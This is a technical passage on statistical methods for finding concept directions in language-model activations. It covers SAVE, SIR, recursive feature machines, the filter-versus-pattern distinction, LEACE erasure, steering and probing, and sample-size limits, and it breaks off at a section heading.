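Li and Zhu (2007), in *Asymptotics for Sliced Average Variance Estimation*, give two assumptions. One is the linearity condition. The other concerns the spread of activations. Let $P$ be the projection onto the central subspace of the standardised activations. The covariance of $Z$ given $PZ$ must equal $I-P$, whatever the value of $PZ$. The covariance within a class then has two parts:

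$$\mathrm{Cov}(Z \mid Y) = (I-P) + P\,\mathrm{Cov}(Z \mid Y)\,P$$

$\mathrm{Cov}(Z \mid Y)$ is the sum of the spread of $Z$ around its mean given $PZ$ and the spread of those means. Subtracting both from $I$ leaves $P\left(I-\mathrm{Cov}(Z \mid Y)\right)P$, so every direction SAVE finds lies in the central subspace.

In the strong-opinion example, $M_{\text{SAVE}}$ has one nonzero eigenvalue, 1.08, with its eigenvector along $z$. In the exclusive-or example, it has two nonzero eigenvalues, both 0.41, and their eigenvectors span the plane.

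SAVE can rank a false direction above the true one when the assumption about spread fails. Let $h_1$ be standard normal, let $h_2 = |h_1|e$ with $e$ independent and standard normal, and let the label be positive when $h_1$ exceeds 1. The mean of $h_2$ given $h_1$ is always zero, so the linearity condition holds and LDA returns exactly the $h_1$ axis. But $h_2$ varies more when $|h_1|$ is large, so its variance differs between the classes. SAVE's eigenvalue is 0.22 for $h_1$ and 0.44 for $h_2$, and more data wouldn't change the order. Activations whose overall length varies from input to input could have this problem, since their coordinates tend to grow and shrink together.

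SAVE is also poor at detecting small differences in means. Li and Zhu note that, under regularity conditions, the space SAVE targets contains the one SIR targets, but a direction in that space can still be hard to find. Suppose two classes differ only in their means, and this difference accounts for 10 per cent of the variance along some direction. SIR's eigenvalue for that direction is 0.1, while SAVE's is 0.01.

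Directional regression, a method from 2007, uses averages and covariances together by comparing pairs of inputs. Let $(Z, Y)$ and $(\tilde Z, \tilde Y)$ be the standardised activations and labels of two inputs drawn independently. The method uses the eigenvectors of

$$M_{\text{DR}} = E\left[\left(2I - E\left[(Z-\tilde Z)(Z-\tilde Z)^{\top} \mid Y, \tilde Y\right]\right)^2\right]$$

The inner average contains the covariances of both classes and the difference between their means. $M_{\text{DR}}$ is exactly twice $M_{\text{SAVE}}$ for a label like "strong opinion", where the means are equal, and four times $M_{\text{SAVE}}$ for two classes of equal size that differ only in their means. Directional regression therefore gives relatively more weight to differences in means than SAVE does, under the same two assumptions.

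With a numeric label, SAVE needs more inputs per slice than SIR. Li and Zhu show that SIR's error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ even with only two inputs per slice, where $n$ is the sample size. SAVE doesn't converge on the right matrix if the number of inputs per slice stays fixed as the sample grows. A researcher who uses SAVE on birth years should therefore choose a few wide slices. With a yes-or-no label, SAVE has the same $1/\sqrt{n}$ rate, although a covariance matrix for 4,096 coordinates has about 8.4 million separate entries to estimate.

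Even estimators that compare class covariances can miss a direction that determines the label. For example, if the label is positive when $z$ is between 0 and 1.177 or below $-1.177$, each class has mean 0 and variance 1, the same as the population. SIR, SAVE and directional regression therefore all miss $z$.

Chen and colleagues avoid this by comparing whole distributions. Their method searches for the direction along which each class's projections are distributed most differently from the projections overall, then searches again among directions orthogonal to those already found. It doesn't need either assumption, and they prove that it recovers the central subspace exactly when activations are normal with equal variance in every direction. However, no formula gives the best direction, so an algorithm has to search for it, which is much harder in thousands of dimensions.

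### Transforming the label

When the label is numeric, another remedy is to square it. Let $Y = z^3 - 3z$. The covariance between $Y$ and $z$ is $E(z^4) - 3E(z^2) = 3 - 3 = 0$, so least squares gives $z$ no weight. The average of $Y(z^2-1)$ is also zero. But the average of $Y^2(z^2-1)$ is 36, so the squared label reveals the direction.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stein-Encoder*, prove that a short list of transformations is enough when the label depends on a single direction. The list is

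$$y, \qquad y^2, \qquad \arctan(ay), \qquad \frac{ay^2}{1+ay^2}$$

where $a$ is a small positive number. For each transformation $T$, the method computes two averages: $E[T(Y)Z]$, which is a vector, and $E[T(Y)(ZZ^{\top}-I)]$, which is a matrix. If the predictors are normal and some further conditions hold, at least one of the eight results is nonzero and identifies the right direction.

Zhang and colleagues designed the method for gene measurements, and it also adjusts for background variables such as a patient's clinical record. They tested it on 2,000 simulated observations, with a response that was partly symmetric in the true direction. The estimated direction was off by about 11 degrees with 20 features and 20 background variables, and by 21 to 26 degrees with 100 features and 400 background variables.

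With unlimited data and fine enough slices, SIR already detects any difference in averages that the vector half of this method can detect, because the mean of $Z$ is zero at every label value exactly when $E[T(Y)Z]$ is zero for every transformation $T$. Under the theorem's conditions, researchers don't need slices and can try four transformations instead of infinitely many.

Transformations can't help with a yes-or-no label. Any function of a label coded 0 or 1 takes at most two values, so

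$$T(Y) = T(0) + \left[T(1)-T(0)\right]Y$$

The constant contributes nothing because $Z$ and $ZZ^{\top}-I$ both average to zero, so every transformation gives a multiple of the result for $Y$ itself. The matrix average finds the strong-opinion direction even without a transformation. All eight averages are zero for the label with cut-offs at 0 and $\pm 1.177$, so the theorem's further conditions must exclude that label.

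### Squared gradients of a fitted predictor

A predictor that can fit curves doesn't need the classes to have different means or covariances. Let $m(h)$ be the mean of the label at activation $h$. If $m$ is smooth, all its gradients lie in the central mean subspace, but averaging them can hide a direction, as it can with Jacobians. In a smoothed version of the strong-opinion example, the probability falls as $z$ approaches zero and rises again on the other side, so the slopes cancel. The squared-gradient matrix, which averages the outer product of each gradient with itself, avoids this:

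$$G = E\left[\nabla m(H)\,\nabla m(H)^{\top}\right]$$

If $v^{\top}Gv = 0$ for a direction $v$, the mean of the label doesn't change along $v$ anywhere in the data, so $v$ isn't needed in the central mean subspace. Yuan and colleagues explain that this is why $G$ spans the whole central mean subspace under mild conditions. In the exclusive-or example with the product $z_1z_2$ as a numeric label, the gradient is $(z_2, z_1)$ and $G$ has eigenvalue 1 in both directions.

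In practice, researchers use the gradients of a fitted predictor $f$, which are harder to estimate than averages or covariances. According to Yuan and colleagues, the usual guarantees for gradient methods get weaker as the number of relevant directions grows, whereas SIR and SAVE keep the $1/\sqrt{n}$ rate. Their own method averages smoothed gradients and recovers that rate if the researcher knows the density of the predictors. For $p$ standard normal predictors and a polynomial of degree $r$, its error bound grows like $p^r/\sqrt{n}$. For a quadratic, keeping the same bound with twice as many predictors would take 16 times as much data.

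An accurate predictor can also have the wrong gradients. If activations lie on a thin sheet, the data contain almost no information about how the label would change perpendicular to the sheet, so the slope of $f$ in that direction depends mostly on the fitting method.

Even perfect gradients of $f$ describe the label, not the network's output. In the earlier example of two noisy copies, these gradients all point along $(4,1)$, whichever copy the network uses.

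### Recursive feature machines on language models

Recursive feature machines belong to this last family. Since 2025, researchers have used them to find and steer concepts in language models. They estimate $G$ in a loop:

1. Fit kernel ridge regression, a flexible method that bases its prediction for an activation mainly on the labels of similar activations.
2. Compute the predictor's gradient at each training activation and average the outer products to estimate $G$.
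3. Redefine the squared distance between two activations as $(h-h')^{\top}G(h-h')$, so that differences along influential directions count for more, and fit the predictor again.

After several rounds, the researcher keeps the $G$ of the best predictor.

The 2025 work applied these machines to concept detection and steering, and compared them with linear probes on open models from 2024. The table gives F1 scores, which account for both missed cases and false alarms and have a maximum of 1. Each score comes from the best single layer.

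| Task | Model | Recursive feature machine | Linear regression | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful requests | Llama 8B | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.564 |
| Harmful requests | Llama 70B | 0.850 | 0.669 | 0.731 |
| Harmful requests | Gemma 9B | 0.736 | 0.684 | 0.736 |
| Toxic messages | Llama 8B | 0.566 | 0.648 | 0.609 |
| Toxic messages | Llama 70B | 0.686 | 0.734 | 0.683 |
| Toxic messages | Gemma 9B | 0.627 | 0.672 | 0.676 |
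| Untruthful answers | Llama 8B | 0.881 | 0.887 | 0.872 |
| Untruthful answers | Llama 70B | 0.909 | 0.907 | 0.907 |
| Untruthful answers | Gemma 9B | 0.881 | 0.871 | 0.844 |

Recursive feature machines did better than linear regression on harmful requests, worse on toxic messages and about equally well on untruthful answers. Results were also mixed when several layers were combined. If these concepts depended heavily on directions that averages miss, the machines would probably have had a more consistent advantage, although they may also have had too little data to find such directions.

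In a test of steering two models to translate Python programs into JavaScript, an AI judge rated recursive feature machines highest, followed by linear and logistic regression. Mean differences and principal components did worse, and principal components never produced a valid translation. But all the methods did about equally well at steering translations into Chinese, German and Spanish.

A 2026 follow-up, *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, suggests that other choices, such as which token supplies the activations, matter at least as much as the estimator. It tested 512 concepts, including moods, fears and kinds of expertise. On Llama-3.1-8B, recursive feature machines successfully steered between 26.6 and 61.3 per cent of them, depending on the choice among four formatting tokens. The token used in the 2025 work gave 49.3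 per cent. Choosing at each layer the token that attended most strongly to the words introducing the concept raised the success rate to 78.2 per cent. The linear methods improved similarly.

The follow-up then replaced the yes-or-no label with a graded one, the token's attention to those words. Linear regression improved, and success with recursive feature machines rose above 90 per cent; they remained the best method overall. With a graded label, SIR is also no longer limited to one direction, because it can cut the label into many slices. But the graded label measures attention to an instruction, not just whether the instruction is there, so its central subspace may differ from that of the yes-or-no label.

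These steering experiments don't test the main theoretical advantage of $G$, because they use only its leading eigenvector. In the exclusive-or example, the two eigenvalues are equal, so the leading eigenvector could be any direction in the plane, and a new sample might give a very different one. The follow-up also used only 400 statements per concept for a model with 4,096 coordinates, so the machines may mostly have found directions along which the class averages differ.

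Steering with a single vector also requires choosing its sign. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* chooses the sign that makes the projections correlate positively with the label. In the strong-opinion example that correlation is zero, so chance would determine the sign. If the network computed "strong opinion" from $|z|$, neither sign would be right, because a large enough step in either direction would turn the concept on for every input. Turning it off would require ablating the direction.

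## The direction that reads a concept and the direction along which activations shift

LDA, least squares and logistic regression all return directions to project activations onto. Researchers often add the same vectors to activations to steer a model. The best direction for projection can be a poor choice for steering, or the reverse, even with unlimited data and activations that meet the linearity condition.

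### Filters and patterns

Neuroscientists ran into this problem when they trained classifiers on recordings of brain activity and read the weights as maps of the brain. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) warned that a surgeon who trusted such a map could cut the wrong tissue and miss the intended target.

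A filter, $w$, is the weight vector that best reads a concept out of the activations through the projection $s = w \cdot H$. A pattern, $a$, is a vector that gives the shift in each activation coordinate when the concept changes. For a yes-or-no label, the pattern is the mean difference $\delta$.

To convert a filter into a pattern, centre the activations at zero and write each one as

$$H = a\,s + \varepsilon$$

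where $\varepsilon$ is the part of the activation that is uncorrelated with $s$. Taking the covariance of both sides with $s$ removes $\varepsilon$ and leaves $\mathrm{Cov}(H,s) = a\,\mathrm{Var}(s)$. Since $s = w \cdot H$, the left side is $\Sigma w$, so

$$a = \frac{\Sigma w}{\mathrm{Var}(s)}$$

The pattern is the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ times the filter, up to scale. LDA and least squares on a yes-or-no label both produce the filter $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$, and multiplying it by $\Sigma$ gives $\delta$.

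With several filters in the columns of $B$, the formula becomes $\Sigma B(B^{\top}\Sigma B)^{-1}$, which is the matrix $C$ from the linearity condition. So if that condition holds, the patterns describe how the average activation changes as the projections change.

### A coordinate that only cancels noise

Let $Y$ be 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let

$$h_1 = Y + n, \qquad h_2 = n + e$$

where $n$ and $e$ are independent normal noise with variances 1 and 0.1. The concept shifts only $h_1$, so the pattern is $(1,0)$. On its own, $h_2$ carries no information about the label.

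But $h_2$ is a good measurement of the noise in $h_1$. The best guess at $n$ from $h_2$ is $h_2/1.1$, because $h_2$ has variance 1.1 and its covariance with $n$ is 1. Subtracting this guess gives $h_1 - h_2/1.1$, so the filter is proportional to $(1.1,-1)$. The LDA formula, with the covariance within each class, gives the same direction:

$$W^{-1}\delta = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1.1 \end{pmatrix}^{-1} \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 11 \\ -10 \end{pmatrix}$$

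The filter is 42 degrees from the pattern. Its large weight on $h_2$ cuts the noise variance from 1 to 0.09 and raises a classifier's accuracy from 69 to 95 per cent.

By Bayes' rule, the log odds of a positive label are $11h_1 - 10h_2 - 5.5$, so the central subspace is the line through the filter. An estimator that recovers this subspace exactly will still be 42 degrees away from the pattern $(1,0)$, the direction in which the concept shifts activations. The pattern describes that shift correctly, but it is the wrong direction to project onto, and it would count as a statistical artefact under the definition given earlier because it lies outside the central subspace.

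A large weight on a coordinate is therefore not evidence that the coordinate responds to the concept, and the sign of the weight doesn't show which way the coordinate responds. In one of Haufe and colleagues' examples, the filter is $(1,2)$ and the pattern is $(1,0)$, so the uninformative coordinate gets twice the weight of the informative one.

They also ran 100 simulations of a classification task with 64 measurement channels, in which a strong distractor overlapped with the signal. Patterns computed from logistic regression correlated with the true pattern at 0.96 to 0.99. The regression weights correlated with it at only 0.44 without a penalty, and at 0.65 to 0.76 with one. The weights were consistently large in one corner of the simulated sensor grid where there was no signal, so they would have passed a significance test there.

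Forcing most of a filter's weights to zero doesn't solve the problem, because its pattern can still be spread over many coordinates. A ridge penalty sometimes moves the filter towards the pattern, but the filter then reads the concept less well.

### The angle depends on the coordinates

Multiplying activations by an invertible matrix $A$ turns a filter $w$ into $(A^{-1})^{\top}w$, and every direction in the central subspace transforms the same way. A pattern $a$ is a difference between activations, so it becomes $Aa$. The dot product $w \cdot a$ stays the same, but the angle between the two vectors generally changes.

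If the network stored $h_2$ at a tenth of its size, the filter would become $(1.1,-10)$ and the pattern would stay at $(1,0)$. The angle between them would rise from 42 degrees to 84, although the activations would contain the same information. After standardisation, the filter and the pattern are both proportional to $\Sigma^{-1/2}\delta$, so the angle is zero. A wide angle thus shows that the activations vary much more in some directions than in others, but gives little information about the concept.

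### Filters and patterns in 150 probes

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* measured the angle in two older open models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The researchers recorded activations while each model wrote out its reasoning, then copied each activation into a run in which the model had to answer immediately. They labeled each activation by whether copying it led to the correct answer. They then trained 150 logistic-regression probes, one for each of 25 tasks at each of three layers in each model.

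| Median cosine similarity | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Pattern and mean difference | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Weights and pattern | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Weights, least similar pair of retrained probes | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Pattern, least similar pair of retrained probes | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The weights were typically about 73 degrees from the pattern in LLaMA and 77 degrees in Qwen, so in both models they were a very poor estimate of the direction in which activations shift.

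The 0.99 in the first row is not very surprising, because the cosine between the pattern and the mean difference would be exactly 1 for LDA. For logistic regression without a penalty, it is 1 if the mean activation is a linear function of the projection onto the weights. The 0.99 is therefore mild evidence that these activations nearly meet this condition. It is only mild because a curve confined to low-variance coordinates would hardly lower the cosine. In the earlier 18-degree example, which violates the condition, logistic regression finds the $h_1$ axis. Its pattern is $(1,0)$ and the mean difference is $(1,1)$, so the cosine is only 0.71.

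The last two rows come from training each probe five times, leaving out a different fifth of the questions each time. Any two versions share three quarters of their training questions, yet the weights changed noticeably. Haufe and colleagues report the same contrast in brain recordings, where filters can differ considerably within a single session with one person while the patterns stay fairly stable. Two filters that point in different directions may still give nearly the same projections, so unstable weights don't imply unstable predictions.

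### How LEACE uses both

LEACE, the erasure method in the BERT and HuBERT study, contains a filter and a pattern. It aims to prevent any linear classifier from detecting a concept while changing activations as little as possible. *LEACE* (2023) proves that linear classifiers cannot detect the concept if and only if every class has the same average activation. When the averages are equal, any linear score also has the same average in every class, so a constant prediction does at least as well under any convex loss.

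The method standardises the activations, deletes the subspace that is correlated with the label, and reverses the standardisation. For a yes-or-no label, the subspace to delete is the line through $u = \Sigma^{-1/2}\delta$. With $\mu$ as the average activation, the erased activation is

$$r(h) = h - \Sigma^{1/2}\,\frac{u u^{\top}}{u^{\top}u}\,\Sigma^{-1/2}(h-\mu)$$

Substituting for $u$ cancels the square roots:

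$$r(h) = h - \frac{w \cdot (h-\mu)}{w \cdot \delta}\;\delta, \qquad w = \Sigma^{-1}\delta$$

The filter $w$ determines how much to remove and the pattern $\delta$ determines the direction of removal.

In the 42-degree example, $r$ leaves $h_2$ unchanged and replaces $h_1$ with $0.5 + h_2/1.1$, so $(2, 1.1)$ becomes $(1.5, 1.1)$. The new value is the overall mean plus the best guess at the noise in $h_1$ given $h_2$, so none of the concept is left. Setting $h_1$ to a constant would also erase the concept, but the mean squared change would be 1.25 instead of 0.34. Deleting the component along the filter changes the activations less, but a classifier can still identify the concept correctly 59 per cent of the time.

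*LEACE* tests the difference by erasing parts of speech, such as noun and verb, at every layer of seven LLaMA and Pythia models with up to 30 billion parameters. In the smallest LLaMA model, this raised prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. An older method that doesn't adjust for correlations between coordinates raised it to 3.24, and erasing random directions had no effect. The older method did more damage in every model, so a researcher who used it alone would have overestimated how much the models rely on parts of speech. But it also lacks the term that keeps the average activation in place, so the missing adjustment for correlations may not explain the whole gap.

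LEACE's guarantee covers only linear classifiers and convex losses. With a label like "strong opinion", where the class averages are equal, LEACE changes nothing. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can still rank the classes better than chance when their averages are equal. Suppose positive inputs always score 0, while negative inputs score $-1$ two thirds of the time and 2 otherwise. Both averages are 0, but a positive input outranks a negative one two times in three. The guarantee also doesn't extend to new data, which is how some gender information survived LEACE in BERT.

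Separating the two roles also fixes the interchange intervention that failed for two noisy copies of a label. In that example, the filter was $(4,1)$ and the pattern was $(1,1)$. If the researcher measures the difference between source and base with the filter but moves the base along the pattern, the base reaches the source at $(1,1)$, and a network that uses either copy outputs "yes".

### Representation vectors and probe vectors

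The shared noise in $h_1$ and $h_2$ might be another concept. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, analyse networks that store many features at once. Each feature $i$ has a value $z_i$ and a representation vector $a_i$, and the activation is the sum

$$H = z_1a_1 + z_2a_2 + \dots + z_ma_m$$

A probe vector $b_i$ recovers the feature if $b_i \cdot H$ is close to $z_i$. This requires $b_i \cdot a_i$ to be close to 1 and $b_i$ to be nearly orthogonal to the other features' representation vectors, but $b_i$ need not resemble $a_i$.

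Suppose a network represents "cat" along $(1,0)$ and "happy" along $(1,1)$. The probe vector for "cat" must be orthogonal to $(1,1)$, so it is $(1,-1)$, which is 45 degrees from the representation vector. This is the 42-degree example with "happy" in place of the shared noise $n$ and with $e$ removed.

The gap can be almost a right angle for every feature simultaneously. To prove this, Garg and colleagues start with $m$ nearly orthogonal vectors $c_i$ of length one. They add the same vector to every representation vector and a different one to every probe vector:

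$$a_i = c_i + \lambda a^{*}, \qquad b_i = c_i + \lambda b^{*}$$

Here $a^{*}$ and $b^{*}$ also have length one and are nearly orthogonal to each other and to every $c_i$. The added vectors barely change $b_i \cdot a_j$, so the probes still work, but the cosine between $a_i$ and $b_i$ falls to about $1/(1+\lambda^2)$. With $\lambda = 3$, the cosine is 0.1, an angle of 84 degrees. At the same $\lambda$, any two representation vectors have a cosine of about 0.9, although the probes tell their features apart.

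This proves that such an arrangement can exist, but training may never produce one. The construction needs long vectors, of length 3.2 when $\lambda = 3$. Garg and colleagues also prove that each feature's representation and probe vectors must nearly coincide if all these vectors have lengths close to 1 and the probes are accurate.

The distinction settles a disagreement among researchers about which weights in a sparse autoencoder give a feature's true direction. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained without labels to express each activation as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. Its encoder weights measure each feature, and its decoder weights rebuild the activation. On Garg and colleagues' account, a feature can have both a probe vector and a representation vector, and neither is truer than the other.

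### Steering with patterns

In the 42-degree example, adding the pattern to the average negative activation moves it from $(0,0)$ to $(1,0)$, the average positive activation. Adding enough of the filter to produce the same score moves it to about $(0.55,-0.50)$ instead. A network that uses only $h_1$ would then respond to about 55% of the intended change.

A more general argument applies when researchers don't know how the network reads the concept. EleutherAI showed that, for a yes-or-no concept, changing activations along the mean difference $\delta$ is optimal in the worst case. Suppose later layers compute some projection $v \cdot H$ whose average is higher for positive inputs, so that $v \cdot \delta$ is positive. Adding $\delta$ raises every such projection, while any other direction lowers at least one of them or leaves it unchanged. For instance, if the network computed $h_1 + 2h_2$,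 adding the pattern $(1,0)$ would raise the result, but adding the filter $(1.1,-1)$ would lower it.

The experimental evidence is less clear. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* built a direction for each question by averaging the activations that had led to the correct answer and subtracting half the average of those that hadn't. Rotating a single activation to point in this direction raised accuracy on immediate answers from 46 to 85 per cent in LLaMA and from 52 to 86 per cent in Qwen. But the activations in the first average were already known to work for that same question. Averaging the directions over a whole task gave no improvement, and the paper did not compare its method with steering by probe weights.

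In the 2025 tests of recursive feature machines, regression weights beat mean differences at steering models to translate Python into JavaScript. The mean difference also includes the shift in anything correlated with the concept. If texts about cats tend to be happier, the mean difference for "cat" will contain some of the "happy" vector, and steering with it will add some happiness too.

### Monitoring with filters

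Monitoring only requires a projection that separates the classes, so the filter is the natural choice. Shafran and Geva's restricted probes steered better than ordinary probes but were slightly less accurate, which roughly fits this distinction between monitoring and steering.

A monitor may also need to detect a concept that doesn't appear in the output. For example, a model might read a report that quotes a toxic message and continue it with the harmless word "removed". In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) traced which internal features contributed to a probe's score and which contributed to the next token. They then ablated features that contributed to only one of the two. In Gemma-2-2B, ablating the features specific to a toxicity probe lowered its score from 102.5 to 41.3 without changing any generated tokens. Ablating those specific to the next token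 changed the token every time and left the score at 101.8.

Selecting features that contribute to only one of the two directions makes some separation likely. The separation was weaker for truthfulness, where ablating the probe's features changed the token in 25 per cent of cases. Still, a toxicity monitor could be useful even if steering along its direction had little effect on the next word.

A filter can fail when the noise changes. Suppose the noise in $h_1$ and $h_2$ becomes independent after deployment but keeps the same variances. Subtracting $h_2$ then adds noise instead of cancelling it, and the filter's accuracy falls from 95 to 64 per cent, below the 69 per cent for $h_1$ alone.

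Haufe and colleagues note that a researcher can use a stored pattern $a$ to compute a new filter when the noise changes. The researcher estimates $\Sigma$ from new activations, which don't need labels, and computes $\Sigma^{-1}a$. In this example the new filter would be $(1,0)$, which brings the accuracy back to 69 per cent. This works only if the concept still shifts activations in the same direction.

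## Sample size, low-variance directions and regularisation

A formula whose target is the right direction can still give a poor estimate of it when there are too few inputs. With thousands of coordinates, even several thousand labelled inputs may be too few, though the resulting probe can still predict the label well.

### How many inputs SIR needs

The classical guarantees for SIR keep the number of coordinates $p$ fixed while the number of inputs $n$ grows. Lin and colleagues let both grow and showed that whether SIR converges depends on the ratio $p/n$. If the ratio tends to zero, SIR converges to the central subspace. If it tends to any positive value, the expected angle between SIR's direction and the true one stays above some positive bound, however large the sample.

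The convergence result requires linearity and coverage. It also requires activations without heavy tails, variances that stay between two positive bounds in every direction, and average activations that change fairly smoothly with the label. The proof of failure uses an easy case, with a structural dimension of 1 and independent standard normal coordinates. In that case SIR doesn't have to invert an estimated covariance matrix, so all the error comes from the slice averages. With real activations, the inversion adds more error.

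In their simulation, the response was the first of $p$ standard normal predictors plus noise of the same variance, and SIR used ten slices. For each fixed ratio $p/n$, from 0.1 to 4, the average angle over 100 runs levelled off above zero as $p$ increased. When they fixed the number of observations at 200 and varied $p$, the angle rose steadily with $p/n$.

A researcher who studies one model has a fixed $p$, so collecting more inputs helps. But the theorem rules out any rule of thumb like "two inputs per coordinate". A study with 8,000 inputs and 4,096 coordinates has a ratio $p/n$ of 0.51, well inside the range where the simulated error persisted.

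When $p$ exceeds $n$, Lin and colleagues keep only the coordinates whose slice averages vary most and run SIR on those. This works if the central subspace involves few coordinates and most pairs of coordinates are uncorrelated. There is little reason to expect either condition to hold in a network. Even in Geiger and colleagues' network with two hidden neurons, the direction for one input involved both neurons.

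Concepts that need several directions are harder still. In practice, SIR often fails to find the whole central subspace when the structural dimension $d$ exceeds 4. Huang, Tian and Lin (2023), in *On the Structural Dimension of Sliced Inverse Regression*, explain why. Let $\kappa$ be the variance of the average activations along the weakest of the $d$ directions that SIR has to find. In the hardest cases, every estimator has a squared error of at least the order of $dp/(n\kappa)$. And if the label is a randomly drawn smooth function of $d$ normal projections, plus noise, $\kappa$ usually shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-\theta d}$ for some positive constant $\theta$. The number of inputs therefore has to grow at least as fast as

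$$d\,p\,e^{\theta d}$$

If $\theta$ were 1, going from one direction to five would multiply the requirement by about 270. The decay probably occurs because a random function of many variables takes any given value at many scattered points, whose average is close to the overall mean.

Concepts in networks aren't random functions, and some are much easier to recover. For example, the averages for seven weekdays arranged in a circle would vary equally along both directions of the circle's plane. The lower bound also applies to SAVE, but not to least squares, which targets the central mean subspace.

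### The error in a mean difference

For a mean difference, we can calculate the typical error directly. Suppose two classes of equal size have average activations a distance of 2 apart, and activations vary around those averages with variance 1 in every direction. Each class average comes from $n/2$ inputs, so the estimated difference in any one coordinate has variance

$$\frac{1}{n/2} + \frac{1}{n/2} = \frac{4}{n}$$

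Over $p$ coordinates, the errors have an expected squared length of $4p/n$. Nearly all of this error is at right angles to the true difference $\delta$, so the squared cosine between the estimate and $\delta$ is roughly

$$\frac{\|\delta\|^2}{\|\delta\|^2 + 4p/n} = \frac{4}{4+4p/n} = \frac{1}{1+p/n}$$

With $p = 4{,}096$, this gives:

| Inputs | Angle from the true direction | Accuracy on new inputs |
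|---:|---:|---:|
| 200 | 78° | 59% |
| 8,000 | 36° | 79% |
| 100,000 | 11° | 84% |

The true direction classifies 84 per cent of inputs correctly, so an error of 36 degrees lowers accuracy by only about 5 points. The direction that is 78 degrees off would classify almost all of its own 200 training inputs correctly, because each of those inputs shifted the estimate towards itself.

Real activations vary more in some directions than in others. The expected squared error is then $4/n$ times the total within-class variance, so a few high-variance directions can account for most of the error.

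In *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) study directions that separate examples of a concept from randomly chosen inputs. They prove that the variance of a direction computed by logistic regression or difference of means falls in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of random inputs. Their experiments on images, tabular data and text roughly agree.

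However, their analysis keeps the concept examples fixed, and these are usually scarcer than the random inputs. A typical concept in one widely used image dataset has about 50 examples. In the example above, 50 positive inputs and unlimited negative ones would leave a squared error of $4{,}096/50 \approx 82$, the same as 100 of each. Runs that reused the same 50 positives with fresh random inputs would agree closely with one another on a direction 78 degrees from the correct one.

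This error may matter less for steering than for interpretation. Adding the noisy estimate to an activation still moves it by $\delta$ on average, and the long random vector added with it may have little effect on the network. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, tested steering methods on two Gemma 2 models and found that mean differences kept a relatively large share of their effect with only a few of the 144 training examples. But even with all 144 examples, the effect was modest. On the smaller model, mean differences raised a judge's rating of how clearly responses expressed the concept by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 2, while a written prompt raised it by 0.96.

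### Why random labels can look learnable

Take $p+1$ activations in general position, which here means that no hyperplane contains all of them. Give each one any label $y_i$ of $-1$ or $1$, and look for weights $w$ and an offset $b$ such that

$$w \cdot h_i + b = y_i \quad \text{for every } i$$

Fitting a linear probe with an intercept exactly to $p+1$ points in $p$ dimensions means solving $p+1$ linear equations in $p+1$ unknowns. These equations have a solution for every choice of labels exactly when the points are in general position, in which case the probe can fit any labelling perfectly. In a plane, a line can separate three points under all eight labellings unless the points are collinear. No line can separate the four corners of a square when opposite corners share a label and adjacent corners have different labels.

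With more than $p+1$ points, a linear probe can no longer fit every possible labelling, but it can still usually fit random labels until the number of points approaches $2(p+1)$. At that number, which is 8,194 when $p$ is 4,096, the chance of a perfect fit is one half. If coin flips decide the labels, a perfect linear probe exists about 98 per cent of the time with 8,000 inputs and almost never with 10,000. Perfect accuracy on 8,000 training inputs is therefore no evidence that the activations contain the concept.

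When the number of coordinates $p$ exceeds the number of training inputs $n$, infinitely many directions fit the training labels, and the penalty on the weights determines which of them the fit returns. *Continuum directions for supervised dimension reduction* (2016) shows that the ridge direction moves from the mean difference to the "maximal data piling" direction as the penalty falls from very large towards zero. All training inputs in a class have exactly the same projection onto the maximal data piling direction, but new inputs won't. The usual LDA formula with a pseudoinverse gives neither of these two directions, so LDA and least squares no longer agree exactly when $p$ exceeds $n$.

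### Shuffled labels

Testing on new inputs exposes a probe that has merely fitted its training sample, unless the new inputs share something with the old ones that the probe can memorise, such as words. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can gain by memorising words. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it the same wherever the word appeared, so a probe could do well only by memorising which label went with each word.

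On activations from ELMo, a language model from 2018, a linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on real parts of speech and 71.2 per cent on random ones. A small neural network scored 97.3 and 92.8 per cent. Its high score on random labels suggests that it could have achieved most of its score on the real ones by memorising. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between a probe's real and random scores its selectivity.

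Selectivity also depends on the activations. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) ran the random task on an untrained model and found that accuracy fell substantially. The task evidently measures both how easily a probe can identify words from the activations and how much the probe can memorise.

A different control shuffles labels between unrelated inputs, so memorising them doesn't help a probe on new data. *Refit the Probe* (2026) trained probes on small networks that solve formal tasks, such as tracking whether a string contains an even number of ones. On that task, accuracy was between 49.8 and 50.2 per cent when each sequence received another sequence's labels, and at least 99.97 per cent with the real labels.

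The best label shuffle preserves any shortcut that the researcher wants to rule out. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, a probe could have predicted whether an activation would lead to the correct answer just from its position in the reasoning. The researchers therefore shuffled labels only among activations from the same position, which left each position's success rate unchanged. They scored each probe by the probability that it ranks a successful activation above a failed one. The probes trained on real labels scored higher than those trained on shuffled labels in all 50 cases at the main layers, by an average of 0.28 in LLaMA and 0.26 in Qwen, so position alone can't explain their performance.

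Passing such a control shows that the label is decodable, but it is only weak evidence that the estimated direction is accurate. In the example with 200 inputs, the estimated mean difference has a typical length of 9.3 with real labels and 9.1 with shuffled ones. A large enough test set would distinguish 59 per cent accuracy from 50, even though the estimated direction is 78 degrees from the true one.

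### Split-half agreement

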